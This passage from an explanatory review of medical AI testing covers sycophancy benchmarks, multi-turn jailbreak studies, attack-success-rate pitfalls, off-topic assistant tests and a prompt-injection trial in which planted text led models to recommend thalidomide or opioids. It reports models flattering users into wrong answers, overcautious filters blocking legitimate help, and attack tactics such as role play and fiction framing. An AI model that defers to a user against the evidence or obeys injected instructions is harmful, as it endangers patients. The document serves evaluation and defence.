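| Senior clinician's suggestion | 54.0 | 31.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| Misleading text as background | 29.9 | 24.2 | 49.0 | 33.6 |
| Same text as retrieved material | 13.5 | 11.1 | 47.8 | 32.6 |
| Claim that information is missing | 65.7 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 85.1 |

With 1,273 questions, chance is unlikely to explain differences of 13 points or more. The prompt made Claude much better at resisting a senior clinician, as a warning about doctors' blind spots should. It also seems to have made Claude less confident in its correct answers when the user asked it to check them. The prompt helped GPT-4.1 resist text that supported a wrong option but made it worse at handling claims that information was missing. A developer who tested the prompt with only one kind of challenge could easily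 misjudge its effect.

The "missing information" result also shows a weakness of the multiple-choice format. If someone points out that a case lacks an important test, a sensible doctor may say the diagnosis is uncertain and order the test. The model had to choose one of four letters, so it could not score a point for responding this way.

### When a system ought to change its answer

Another doctor's disagreement is evidence, so a system should take it into account. The weight it deserves depends on the doctor's reliability and the system's confidence in its original answer.

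Suppose the system thinks the man with chest pain is having a heart attack with probability *p*, and the only alternative is indigestion. A colleague says it is indigestion. The colleague is right with probability *r*, whichever condition the man has, and has reached this opinion independently. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a heart attack becomes

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

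If a colleague is right 80% of the time, a system that was 90% confident should lower its confidence to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, and keep its diagnosis. A system that was 75% confident should lower its confidence to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or about 43%, so indigestion is now the more likely diagnosis. In general, the system should change its diagnosis when the colleague's reliability is higher than its own confidence. The same threshold applies to four options if the system's remaining doubt and the colleague's mistakes are each spread evenly over the other three.

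If a second colleague independently agreed with the first, the original 90% probability would fall to 36%. But it should stay at 69% if the first colleague merely repeated the objection.

A model may need to give the same advice even after it changes its diagnosis. For example, a 43% chance of a heart attack is more than enough reason to call an ambulance. MedQA-Followup records only which letter the model picked, so it can't distinguish a reasonable loss of confidence from a dangerous change in advice.

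The benchmark also rewards stubbornness, since every suggested letter is wrong and a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. In some cases, a model that switched to a wrong answer may have reasonably deferred to a senior clinician, whose reliability is not given in the follow-up.

Other losses are much harder to justify. A request to check assumptions contains no evidence about the patient, and if reconsidering changes accuracy, it should improve it. The misleading texts contained general medical claims but no new findings. In one case, MedGemma 27B was asked what share of the people infected in a hepatitis outbreak had died. It correctly calculated 4%, then chose 25% because that was supposedly the answer checker's expected answer.

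In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to separate reasonable changes from mere agreement. They attribute the same opinion either to the user or to an unnamed third party and ask the model for its probabilities. The opinion is equally good evidence in both cases, so any extra shift towards the user suggests bias. They also check whether a model's final probability follows from its own earlier estimates by Bayes' rule. Their tasks cover conversations, morals and customs, but a tester could do the same with diagnoses.

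### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy is a model's excessive agreement with its user. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it narrowly as affirming a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct. In medicine, *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models produced false information in response to plainly illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to see the mistake. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with increasingly strong objections and measured how far they resisted at each turn.

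The models in MedQA-Followup date from 2025. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer models on diagnosis. The researchers rewrote 1,391 cases in the first person and asked nine models for a ranked list of five diagnoses, without giving them answer options. A simulated patient then argued for a wrong diagnosis in three further messages without adding symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Both lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the MedQA cases. The researchers chose these two models because the most widely used chat assistants offered them free, so stronger paid models may do better.

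Counting only how often a model adopts the patient's belief would miss much of the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, most often to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. When patients expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the nine models changed their leading diagnosis in an average of 65% of conversations. Such doubt gives a model almost no information, so Bayes' rule would justify very little change. Not all of these changes were harmful, because many of the cases came from a set so difficult that the first diagnosis was often wrong.

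Some models rejected absurd claims. When the patient insisted they had a disease that the researchers had invented, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted the diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, accepted it in half.

Answers can also get worse when nobody objects. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used 238 real conversations in which patients asked physicians follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 16.2 points lower on the third questions. The later questions may have been harder, but a model was also more likely to be wrong after it had made a mistake. A test of sycophancy therefore needs a control conversation of the same length without an objection.

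Telling a model not to be sycophantic helps only partly. In MedPRESS, such an instruction reduced unsafe agreement from 58% to 44% of replies. It may also make the model reject useful corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models follow a mistaken user through the same process by which they accept useful corrections. They gave four recent models general-knowledge questions with an answer suggested by the user or by a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. On half of the questions, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the users' suggestions and 98% of those from trustworthy sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% and 27%, so it resisted users much better but also rejected many good corrections. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt both wrong and right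 suggestions.

The four models followed a source more often when the question gave it a higher record of accuracy, so they did respond to the quality of the evidence. They were about as likely to follow a user's mistake when only a private grader would see the answer. This suggests they were giving the claim too much weight as evidence, not just trying to please the user. It could also explain why material presented as retrieved was so effective in MedQA-Followup.

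A model can resist wrong suggestions and still accept right ones. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) first gave models a wrong option and "none of the above". If a model correctly declined the wrong option, they then suggested another. On MedQA questions, GPT-5.2 accepted 93.1% of the correct suggestions and 4.2% of the wrong ones. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47.7% and 49.2%, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. On harder cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the correct suggestions but also 20.1% of the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues suggested each option without arguing for it, so GPT-5.2's good result does not show that it would withstand the kind of misleading text that halved GPT-4.1's accuracy.

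## Adversarial conversations aimed at safety rules: MultiTurnPSB and JMedEthicBench

Most users in the previous tests were simply mistaken. An adversarial user wants something the system should withhold, such as a dose of a drug that nobody has prescribed, and keeps asking after a refusal.

The first medical safety tests used single messages. MedSafetyBench, from 2024, uses the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and PatientSafetyBench has 466 questions that a patient might ask. Recent commercial models do fairly well on such tests. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with 1,100 requests about poisoning, overdose and similar harms. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe content in 0.2% of its replies, GPT-5.5 in 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 7.8% and Grok-4.3 in 8.7%. These figures don't measure how the models respond when the user asks again.

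### How to automate a persistent user

The tester starts with a seed request that the system should decline or answer with a warning. After each reply, a second model, the attacker, reads the conversation and writes the user's next message. This continues for a fixed number of turns or until the system fails. A grader model marks each of the system's replies.

Attackers mostly try to persuade the model by adding urgency or emotion, claiming professional authority, presenting the request as research or fiction, or moving in small steps from a harmless question to a harmful one. Honest users do some of these things too. A nurse may truthfully say she is a nurse, and a chatbot usually has no way to check.

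### Four turns with two models

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) extended the PatientSafetyBench questions into conversations with four user messages, starting with the original question. It compared three attacks. The fixed-template attack used follow-ups prepared in advance. The template-adaptive attack kept the same order of tactics, but a model reworded each message based on the previous reply. In the live attack, GPT-4o mini chose its own tactics. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full violation), and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

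| Tested model | Attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fixed template | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Template-adaptive | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Live | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Both models date from 2025. The difference between their unsafe rates at the first turn could be due to chance, so a single-turn test would not have distinguished them. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1 mini's rate is 19 times Claude's.

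Sheoran and Hao describe four patterns. They call GPT-4.1 mini's rise under live attack "compliance creep", although almost all of it happened at the second turn. They say the template attacks show "diminishing returns", which fits the fixed template but not the adaptive one, whose rate was highest at the end. They report "pattern recognition" in Claude, which named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. The last pattern, a spike followed by a fall, appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the attacker. The fall is an artefact, because the attacking Claude refused to write 54% of the fourth-turn messages and the software passed its refusals to the tested model as if a user had sent them.

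The 19-fold gap also depends on counting only the last turn. A patient who gets a dangerous answer at the first turn has already read it, even if the model refuses later. Claude's first reply was unsafe in 31.8% of conversations, so at least that share of its conversations contained an unsafe reply. Even if every GPT-4.1 mini conversation contained one, the gap would be only about threefold. The two models still respond to pressure in opposite ways, which is the more useful finding.

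GPT-4.1 mini's first replies were rated unsafe for 69.7% of the questions about misdiagnosis, such as one from a patient with a headache and blurred vision who asks what they have. High first-turn rates like this may partly reflect the rubric, which gives its safest score to a refusal and so may penalise a reply that discusses possible causes and sends the patient to a doctor. The questions that invite harmful advice are better evidence that safety breaks down under pressure. On those questions, the live attack raised the unsafe rate from 6.1% to 61.6%.

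Sheoran and Hao conclude that an attacker's choice of tactic matters much more than the wording of its messages, because the live attack did far better than the adaptive template. But 51% of the live attacker's second messages restated the request without any particular tactic, so repeating the request may account for much of the effect. The grader saw only the latest message and reply, and a live attacker can change its request, so the fourth replies may also answer somewhat different questions from the first.

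Neither model had a system prompt, so Sheoran and Hao treat the results as a lower bound on the safety of real products. Real products are probably at least this safe, but the system prompt in MedQA-Followup made GPT-4.1 worse at handling one kind of challenge.

### A classifier that warns the model

Sheoran and Hao also tested a defence in which a classifier sorts the user's message into one of five risk categories, or marks it as harmless, before GPT-4.1 mini answers. If the classifier finds a risk, the software adds a label to the message that names the risk and the expected behaviour, but it blocks nothing. The defence reduced the share of unsafe replies under live attack from 77.7% to 46.1% at the second turn and from 78.8% to 26.6% at the fourth.

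By the fourth turn, the classifier chose the right category only 48.5% of the time, but it still identified nearly every message as risky. A warning about the wrong risk seems to have been better than no warning.

The main drawback is false alarms. The classifier, itself GPT-4.1 mini, flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts, and a version using Claude Sonnet flagged 16. These prompts come from XSTest, a general set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, so the rate for ordinary patients' questions is probably lower. Sheoran and Hao did not measure how many of the flagged requests the model then refused.

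Li and colleagues tested filters that do block messages, using 1,000 medical exam questions as the harmless set. The last column of the table is a calculation of how many alarms would be correct if one message in 100 were harmful.

| Classifier | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.6% | 45% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 99.1% | 16% | 6% |
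| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 46.0% | 0.2% | 70% |

The first two rows use different messages from the last two, so the table can't be used to rank all four classifiers. It does show that a high detection rate is not enough, because about seven in eight of the messages Llama Guard blocks would be legitimate.

Blocking can also deny help to people who need it. Llama Guard reduced a small Llama model's rate of unsafe replies from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the model's score for safe, useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100.

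### Fifty thousand conversations in Japanese

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 67 ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Five models each wrote ten harmful questions per guideline, or 3,350 in all, and the team kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused. DeepSeek-R1 then made repeated attacks, compared the results and drew seven general strategies from them. Four models each wrote a conversation for every pairing of question and strategy. Of the 54,180 combinations, more than 52,000 produced a usable conversation.

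For the test, the team drew five conversations for each pairing of guideline and strategy. It sent these 2,345 conversations, each with three user messages, to 22 models. Two model graders scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

| Group | Models | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Above 9 at every turn |
| Commercial | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | Between 8 and 9 |
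| General open models | Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B | 5.60 and 6.40 on average |
| Medical open models | II-Medical 8B, II-Medical 32B | 4.50 and 4.85 on average, below 4 by the third turn |

These are models from 2025, and the benchmark has no published results for their successors among the leading commercial systems.

Across all models, the median score fell from 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 and then 5.5. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that conversation makes models less safe, but the scores could also fall because the requests become more harmful. In the example they print, the attacker opens with a harmless academic question and asks for something harmful only at the end. A model could score 10 and then 1 in such a conversation because it would have answered the last request anyway. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would also have to send the final request by itself. MultiTurnPSB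 has a better baseline because its first message already contains the risky question.

The attack messages in *JMedEthicBench* are also scripted, so they do not adapt to the model's replies. The high scores of the Claude and GPT-5 models may therefore not hold against a live attacker.

### Why did the medical models do worse?

Developers usually make a medical model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised examples. The II-Medical models are fine-tuned versions of the two Qwen3 models in the table, and each scored lower than the model it came from, so size cannot explain the difference. The Japanese language cannot explain it either. Liu and colleagues gave six medical models comparable tests in English, and all six did worse than in Japanese. The share of conversations without a severe failure was 8% to 16% in English and 14% to 36% in Japanese.

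One proposed explanation is that a model forgets some of its earlier safety training as it learns new material. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often on two older models after they were fine-tuned on harmless data such as maths problems and code, so the training data need not be medical. Another explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, as research cited in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) suggests. If so, a little further training on how to begin an answer could undo much of that safety training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* points to the content of the training, since medical question sets reward a model for answering and may teach it that every question deserves an answer.

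These explanations are compatible, and *JMedEthicBench* cannot show which of them apply because it compares only finished models. None of them makes the damage inevitable. In Li and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe content in 1.6% of replies, compared with 61.2% for a medical version called UltraMedical but only 4.8% for another medical version.

The choice of test matters as well, since UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model in the robotic attendant study.

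Developers can also add safety training after the medical training. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026), in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, did this with four models. The attack success rate fell from 15% to 7% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 14% to 8% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model barely improved, and the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 17% to 22%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model should therefore rerun the safety tests on its own version and compare the results with the original model's.

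### Equal diagnoses, unequal safeguards

Two models can diagnose equally well and still differ greatly in what they refuse. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems in February and March 2025 using records from ten Chinese hospitals. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot tied for first, each with fully correct diagnoses in 30 of 47 cases (64%).

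The researchers then asked each model 50 times to write convincing health disinformation. If it declined a request, they tried up to three more times, presenting the request as fiction or giving the model a role to play. The table shows the share of requests that had succeeded by each round.

| System | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o reasoning, in Copilot | 38% | 68% | 70% |
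| All seven systems | 36% | – | 86% |

DeepSeek-R1 withstood every attempt in only 2% of cases, compared with 30% for the Copilot system. A single-turn test would have missed this weakness, because after the direct request alone DeepSeek-R1 looked slightly safer than the Copilot system, though that difference could be due to chance.

The exact percentages deserve less weight. The 50 requests covered only 14 topics, one per medical specialty, so they are far fewer than 50 independent tests. Some topics were also debatable, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, and agreeing to write about those is not a serious failure. GPT models refused more often in Copilot than in ChatGPT, which Yang and colleagues attribute to extra safeguards in Copilot. The comparison with DeepSeek therefore partly reflects differences between products, not just models.

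### What an attack success rate depends on

DeepSeek-R1's rise from 24% to 98% came from allowing more attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily differences in the number of attempts can mislead. It examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but gave its own attack 392 tries at each request and the rival only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

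Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, without any attack. They repeated each request 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study that sent each of the same requests once reported a 31% success rate. A tester who allows many attempts should therefore check whether an elaborate attack works better than repeating the plain request.

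A stronger attacker also draws out more unsafe replies. At the second turn of *MultiTurnPSB*, 28.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unsafe when the attacker was GPT-4o mini, and 49.4% when it was another Claude. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) used an attacker that could combine six tools over up to five rounds and stopped as soon as it succeeded. The attacker overturned 94% of the exam answers that models had first got right, and 69% for o4-mini, the most resistant model. Several of the tools rewrite the question or add answer options, so part of this result reflects harder questions.

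The live attack's success rate also depends on the grader's threshold. The 78.8% rate against GPT-4.1 mini counts every reply with a score of 3 or more. Counting only full violations would lower it to 8%, or 38 of 466 conversations.

Mistakes by the grader can create differences between equally safe models. Let *a* be the true share of unsafe replies, *t* the share of unsafe replies that the grader catches, and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as unsafe. The rate a tester should expect to report is

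*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

Suppose two models both fail half the time. If the grader catches 90% of one model's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the reported failure rate is 60%. If the figures for the other model are 76% and 16%, the reported rate is 46%. The grader is right 80% of the time in both cases, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors differ between the models. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly flagged 4% of safe replies, a perfectly safe model would have about the same reported failure rate as Claude did at the fourth turn of *MultiTurnPSB*.

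The choice of seed requests also affects the rate of unsafe replies. In Li and colleagues' test, Grok-4.3's rate was 8.7%, but about 83 of its 96 unsafe replies came from one of the ten categories, chemical and biological weapons. Without that category, Grok would have looked much safer than GPT-5.5. Other sets include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found one set that treats a request for tips on adult dating apps as a violation.

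For these reasons, the 4% from *MultiTurnPSB*, the 98% from the DeepSeek study and the 94% from Pan and colleagues should not be compared directly. A hospital choosing between two products should test both with the same seeds, attacker, number of attempts and grader, and check the grader's errors separately for each product.

### Keeping a system to its assigned purpose

Many medical products have a narrower job than answering health questions. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one that only helps patients book medical appointments. They asked each assistant 50 questions within its job and 3,351 general-knowledge questions outside it. They asked the off-topic questions plainly, then disguised them to resemble the assistant's normal work.

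If *A* is the share of proper questions that the assistant accepts, and *R* is its average refusal rate for plain and disguised off-topic questions, its score is

2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. An assistant therefore cannot get a good score by refusing everything.

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
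|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025. One lapse can also make the next more likely. When playing a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 68.9% of disguised questions at first, but only 2.8% after answering one.

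Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user message for the model to return to its system prompt. Llama 3.3's score rose to 95.0, and it still accepted 98.3% of proper questions. The same reminder raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal of disguised questions from 37.3% to 93.8%, but it also lowered its acceptance of proper questions from 96.7% to 56.6%, which is too low for a useful booking assistant.

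The off-topic questions are harmless, so a wrong answer shows that the assistant broke the developer's limits but is little evidence of medical danger. A medical version of the test would also need an exception for emergencies. If the man with chest pain mentions his symptoms while asking for an appointment next week, a booking assistant that kept strictly to its job would offer him a date, when it should tell him to call an ambulance.

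## Instructions hidden in the system's input: a prompt-injection trial

The users in the adversarial conversations wanted the system to misbehave. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in the text that the model reads, so the user may be honest.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents reach the model as one text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a document. But the same computation processes every part, so this training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a document without ruling it out.

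In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way, and he thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

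Medical documents make the problem harder because they contain many legitimate instructions. A discharge letter may tell the family doctor to stop a drug, and a model that ignored all such sentences would not be very useful.

### Who could plant the text

A compromised browser plug-in could alter a patient's message before it reaches the model. A web page could contain instructions for any chatbot that reads it during a search, and so could a record uploaded in a hospital. BJGP Life's *Prompt injection attacks* describes an agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks) that reads a practice's incoming letters, arranges investigations and books appointments. Anyone who can send the practice a letter could try to give the agent instructions.

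*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to get around a model's safeguards, as in the adversarial conversations. The system can safely refuse a jailbreaker, who wants the unsafe answer, but the victim of an injection has usually asked a reasonable question and still needs an answer. A tester should therefore check that the system ignores the planted text and still gives the right advice. The same person can also use both methods. For example, a patient who wants opioids could plant a sentence in an uploaded record to deceive the doctor who relies on the system's summary.

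### The trial in *JAMA Network Open*

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small commercial models on 12 scenarios. Five board-certified clinicians sorted the scenarios by the harm that the attacker's advice could do:

- Moderate (three scenarios): red ginseng for diabetes, high blood pressure or an infection in pregnancy, where it could delay proper care.
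- High (four): red ginseng during cancer treatment or for rectal bleeding, and the opioid oxycodone for a cough.
- Extremely high (five): oxycodone for a headache or dental pain, the painkiller meperidine with an antidepressant that makes it dangerous, and thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy. Both of the last two drugs can cause severe birth defects.

Each simulated dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and at the third turn the patient asked for treatment. The software added the injected text to that request. Some injections used the patient's own details to make the advice seem suitable, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model gave an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation at the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the researchers checked at the sixth turn whether the bad advice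 remained. They ran every scenario three times per model with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 216 dialogues.

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which follow from the paper's counts.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Still present at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 36 (90–100%) | 30 of 36 (68–92%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 (90–100%) | 31 of 36 (71–94%) |
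| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (68–92%) | 14 of 36 (25–55%) |
| All three | 102 of 108, or 94% (88–97%) | 75 of 108, or 69% (60–77%) |

These intervals are too narrow because the three runs of a scenario usually agreed. With a correlation of about 0.65 between runs, the 108 dialogues provide about as much information as 47 independent ones. Adjusting for this widens the overall interval at the fourth turn to about 84–98%.

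In the control dialogues, the models gave the unsafe advice at the fourth turn in four of 108 cases by one of the paper's counts and in one by another. By either count, the injection clearly caused most of the failures.

The severity of the potential harm made little difference to how often the injections succeeded. The paper reports success in 33 of 36 extremely harmful dialogues and 42 of 45 highly harmful ones, both above 90%, but its list of scenarios implies that these two figures are swapped. The only consistent resistance came from Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

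The advice persisted less often in scenarios involving more dangerous drugs. It lasted to the sixth turn in 41 of 45 dialogues in the five scenarios where red ginseng was the only target, but in 34 of 63, or 54% (42–66%), in the other seven. The opioid controls also produced mildly inappropriate advice at the sixth turn in ten of 36 dialogues, compared with 18 of 36 after an injection. The models' usual tendency to suggest opioids may therefore explain over half of those 18 cases.

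In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three leading models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario. They placed hidden instructions before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in five of five runs (57–100%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five (38–96%). None of the 15 control runs produced the recommendation. The trial shows that strong models could fail this way, but one scenario with five runs per model is too little to establish how often they would.

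### What the attacker was allowed to do

The injected text arrived as part of the patient's own message, which a model is supposed to follow, so training it to ignore instructions in documents would not have helped. The attack also assumes that malicious code already controls the patient's browser or another component between the patient and the model. Such code could often change the displayed reply directly, without manipulating the model.

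The trial therefore measured general-purpose models under a generous assumption about access. It did not measure a deployed configuration with its own filters, search step and clinical review. For an attack through a retrieved document, the chance that harmful advice reaches the patient is

P(planted) × P(retrieved) × P(followed) × P(not caught)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an attacker has planted a document, the search step selects it for 20% of relevant questions, the model follows it 60% of the time, and the filters miss half of the resulting replies. The overall rate is 6%. Lee and colleagues' design sets every factor except P(followed) to one. That is a sensible way to study a model, but 94% is then an estimate of one factor. The other factors may not be small either, because an attacker can write a document to match one particular question.

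*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared injections in the user's message with injections in retrieved documents. Without added defences, the 13 open models gave severely harmful answers in 64% to 99% of cases when the injection was in the message and 2% to 64% when it was in a document. Document injections still led to moderate or worse harm in 53% to 92% of cases. The two sets contained different kinds of question, so the injection's location may not explain the whole gap. The model grader returned no readable verdict in 27% of cases, and the benchmark counted these as unsafe. Every document test began with the poisoned document already retrieved, so *MPIB* does not test the search step.

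### Newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed all five of its thalidomide runs, did far better in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to redirect 13 models through emails, files, web pages and other outside content. A few of the scenarios involved healthcare tools. To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the model's reply. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate, and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest.

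Much of the difference from the medical trial comes from what each study counted. The competition counted every failed draft, whereas Lee and colleagues repeated a finished attack. The competitors also had to work through outside content, but they could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, advantages a real attacker often lacks.

Models released in 2026 resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, no attack worked in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly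 more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The product a model is used in can affect its vulnerability to prompt injection more than the model's version does. VentureBeat reported February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 prompt-injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain after 25 tries, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

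These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent takes a forbidden action, such as sending private data. They provide less evidence about whether it would recommend the wrong drug. The new models' makers could test this by rerunning the 12 medical scenarios.

### Writing a threat model and testing each layer

A threat model is a written statement of what a system must protect, who might attack it, what an attacker can read or change, and what would count as a successful attack. Without one, an attack success rate has no clear meaning. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into the conditions and steps that could lead to it. One of its trees concerns blocking access to patient records, for example by flooding the model with requests. A test of medical advice would miss this danger.

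*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) presents a threat model for an application that drafts hospital reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19. It lists patient records, the accuracy of the report, hidden instructions and the library of reference X-rays as things to protect. It also names three attackers: one who can alter requests on their way to the server, one who can write in a patient's free-text fields, and one who can write in the X-ray library.

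The threat model then determines what to test at each layer:

- **Separation of inputs.** The tester puts the same passage in the user's message, in a record and in a retrieved document, with a harmless passage as a control.
- **Filters.** The tester counts the attacks they catch and the genuine clinical notes they block, and lets an attacker reword the text. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording.
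- **Permissions.** The tester assumes that the attacker controls the model completely and checks what it could then read, send or order. This test can use a simple program that makes forbidden requests in place of the model.

David C advises that a model reading text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. An agent that reads letters from strangers should therefore be unable to prescribe.

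Kearns compared the original application, in which one agent had every tool, with a redesign that split the work among several agents. In the redesign, the server assembled the prompts, a filter screened requests, and a fixed list set which tools each agent could use. Kearns tested both designs with five small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Attack | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
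|---|---|---|
| Altered request | 59% (49–68%) | Route closed |
| Any goal, through the X-ray library | 31% (23–41%) | 10% (6–17%) |
| Any goal, through text fields | 42% (33–52%) | 25% (18–34%) |
| Changed Covid-19 finding, through the library | 48% (35–62%) | 20% (11–33%) |
| Changed Covid-19 finding, through text fields | 77% (59–88%) | 73% (56–86%) |
| Stolen data, misused tools or a replaced report | 22% (15–30%) | 2.5% (1–7%) |

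The last three rows regroup the attacks through the library and text fields by goal. Permissions worked well against attacks that needed an action outside the agent's job. In six trials the model tried to make the forbidden tool call and the list blocked it. But to change the Covid-19 finding, the agent only had to write a report, which its job required. Attacks with this goal made up 32 of the 35 that still succeeded.

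Moving prompt assembly to the server closed the attack route most like the one in Lee and colleagues' trial. Developers of a patient chatbot can't fully apply this fix, because the patient's message has to come from the patient's device.

Kearns scored all the attacks alone, ran each one once per model and design, and sorted them by goal after seeing the results. These weaknesses matter little for a drop as large as 22% to 2.5%, but they make small differences between models uninformative. The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, so the added security did not make the system less useful.

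### Injections that read like clinical notes

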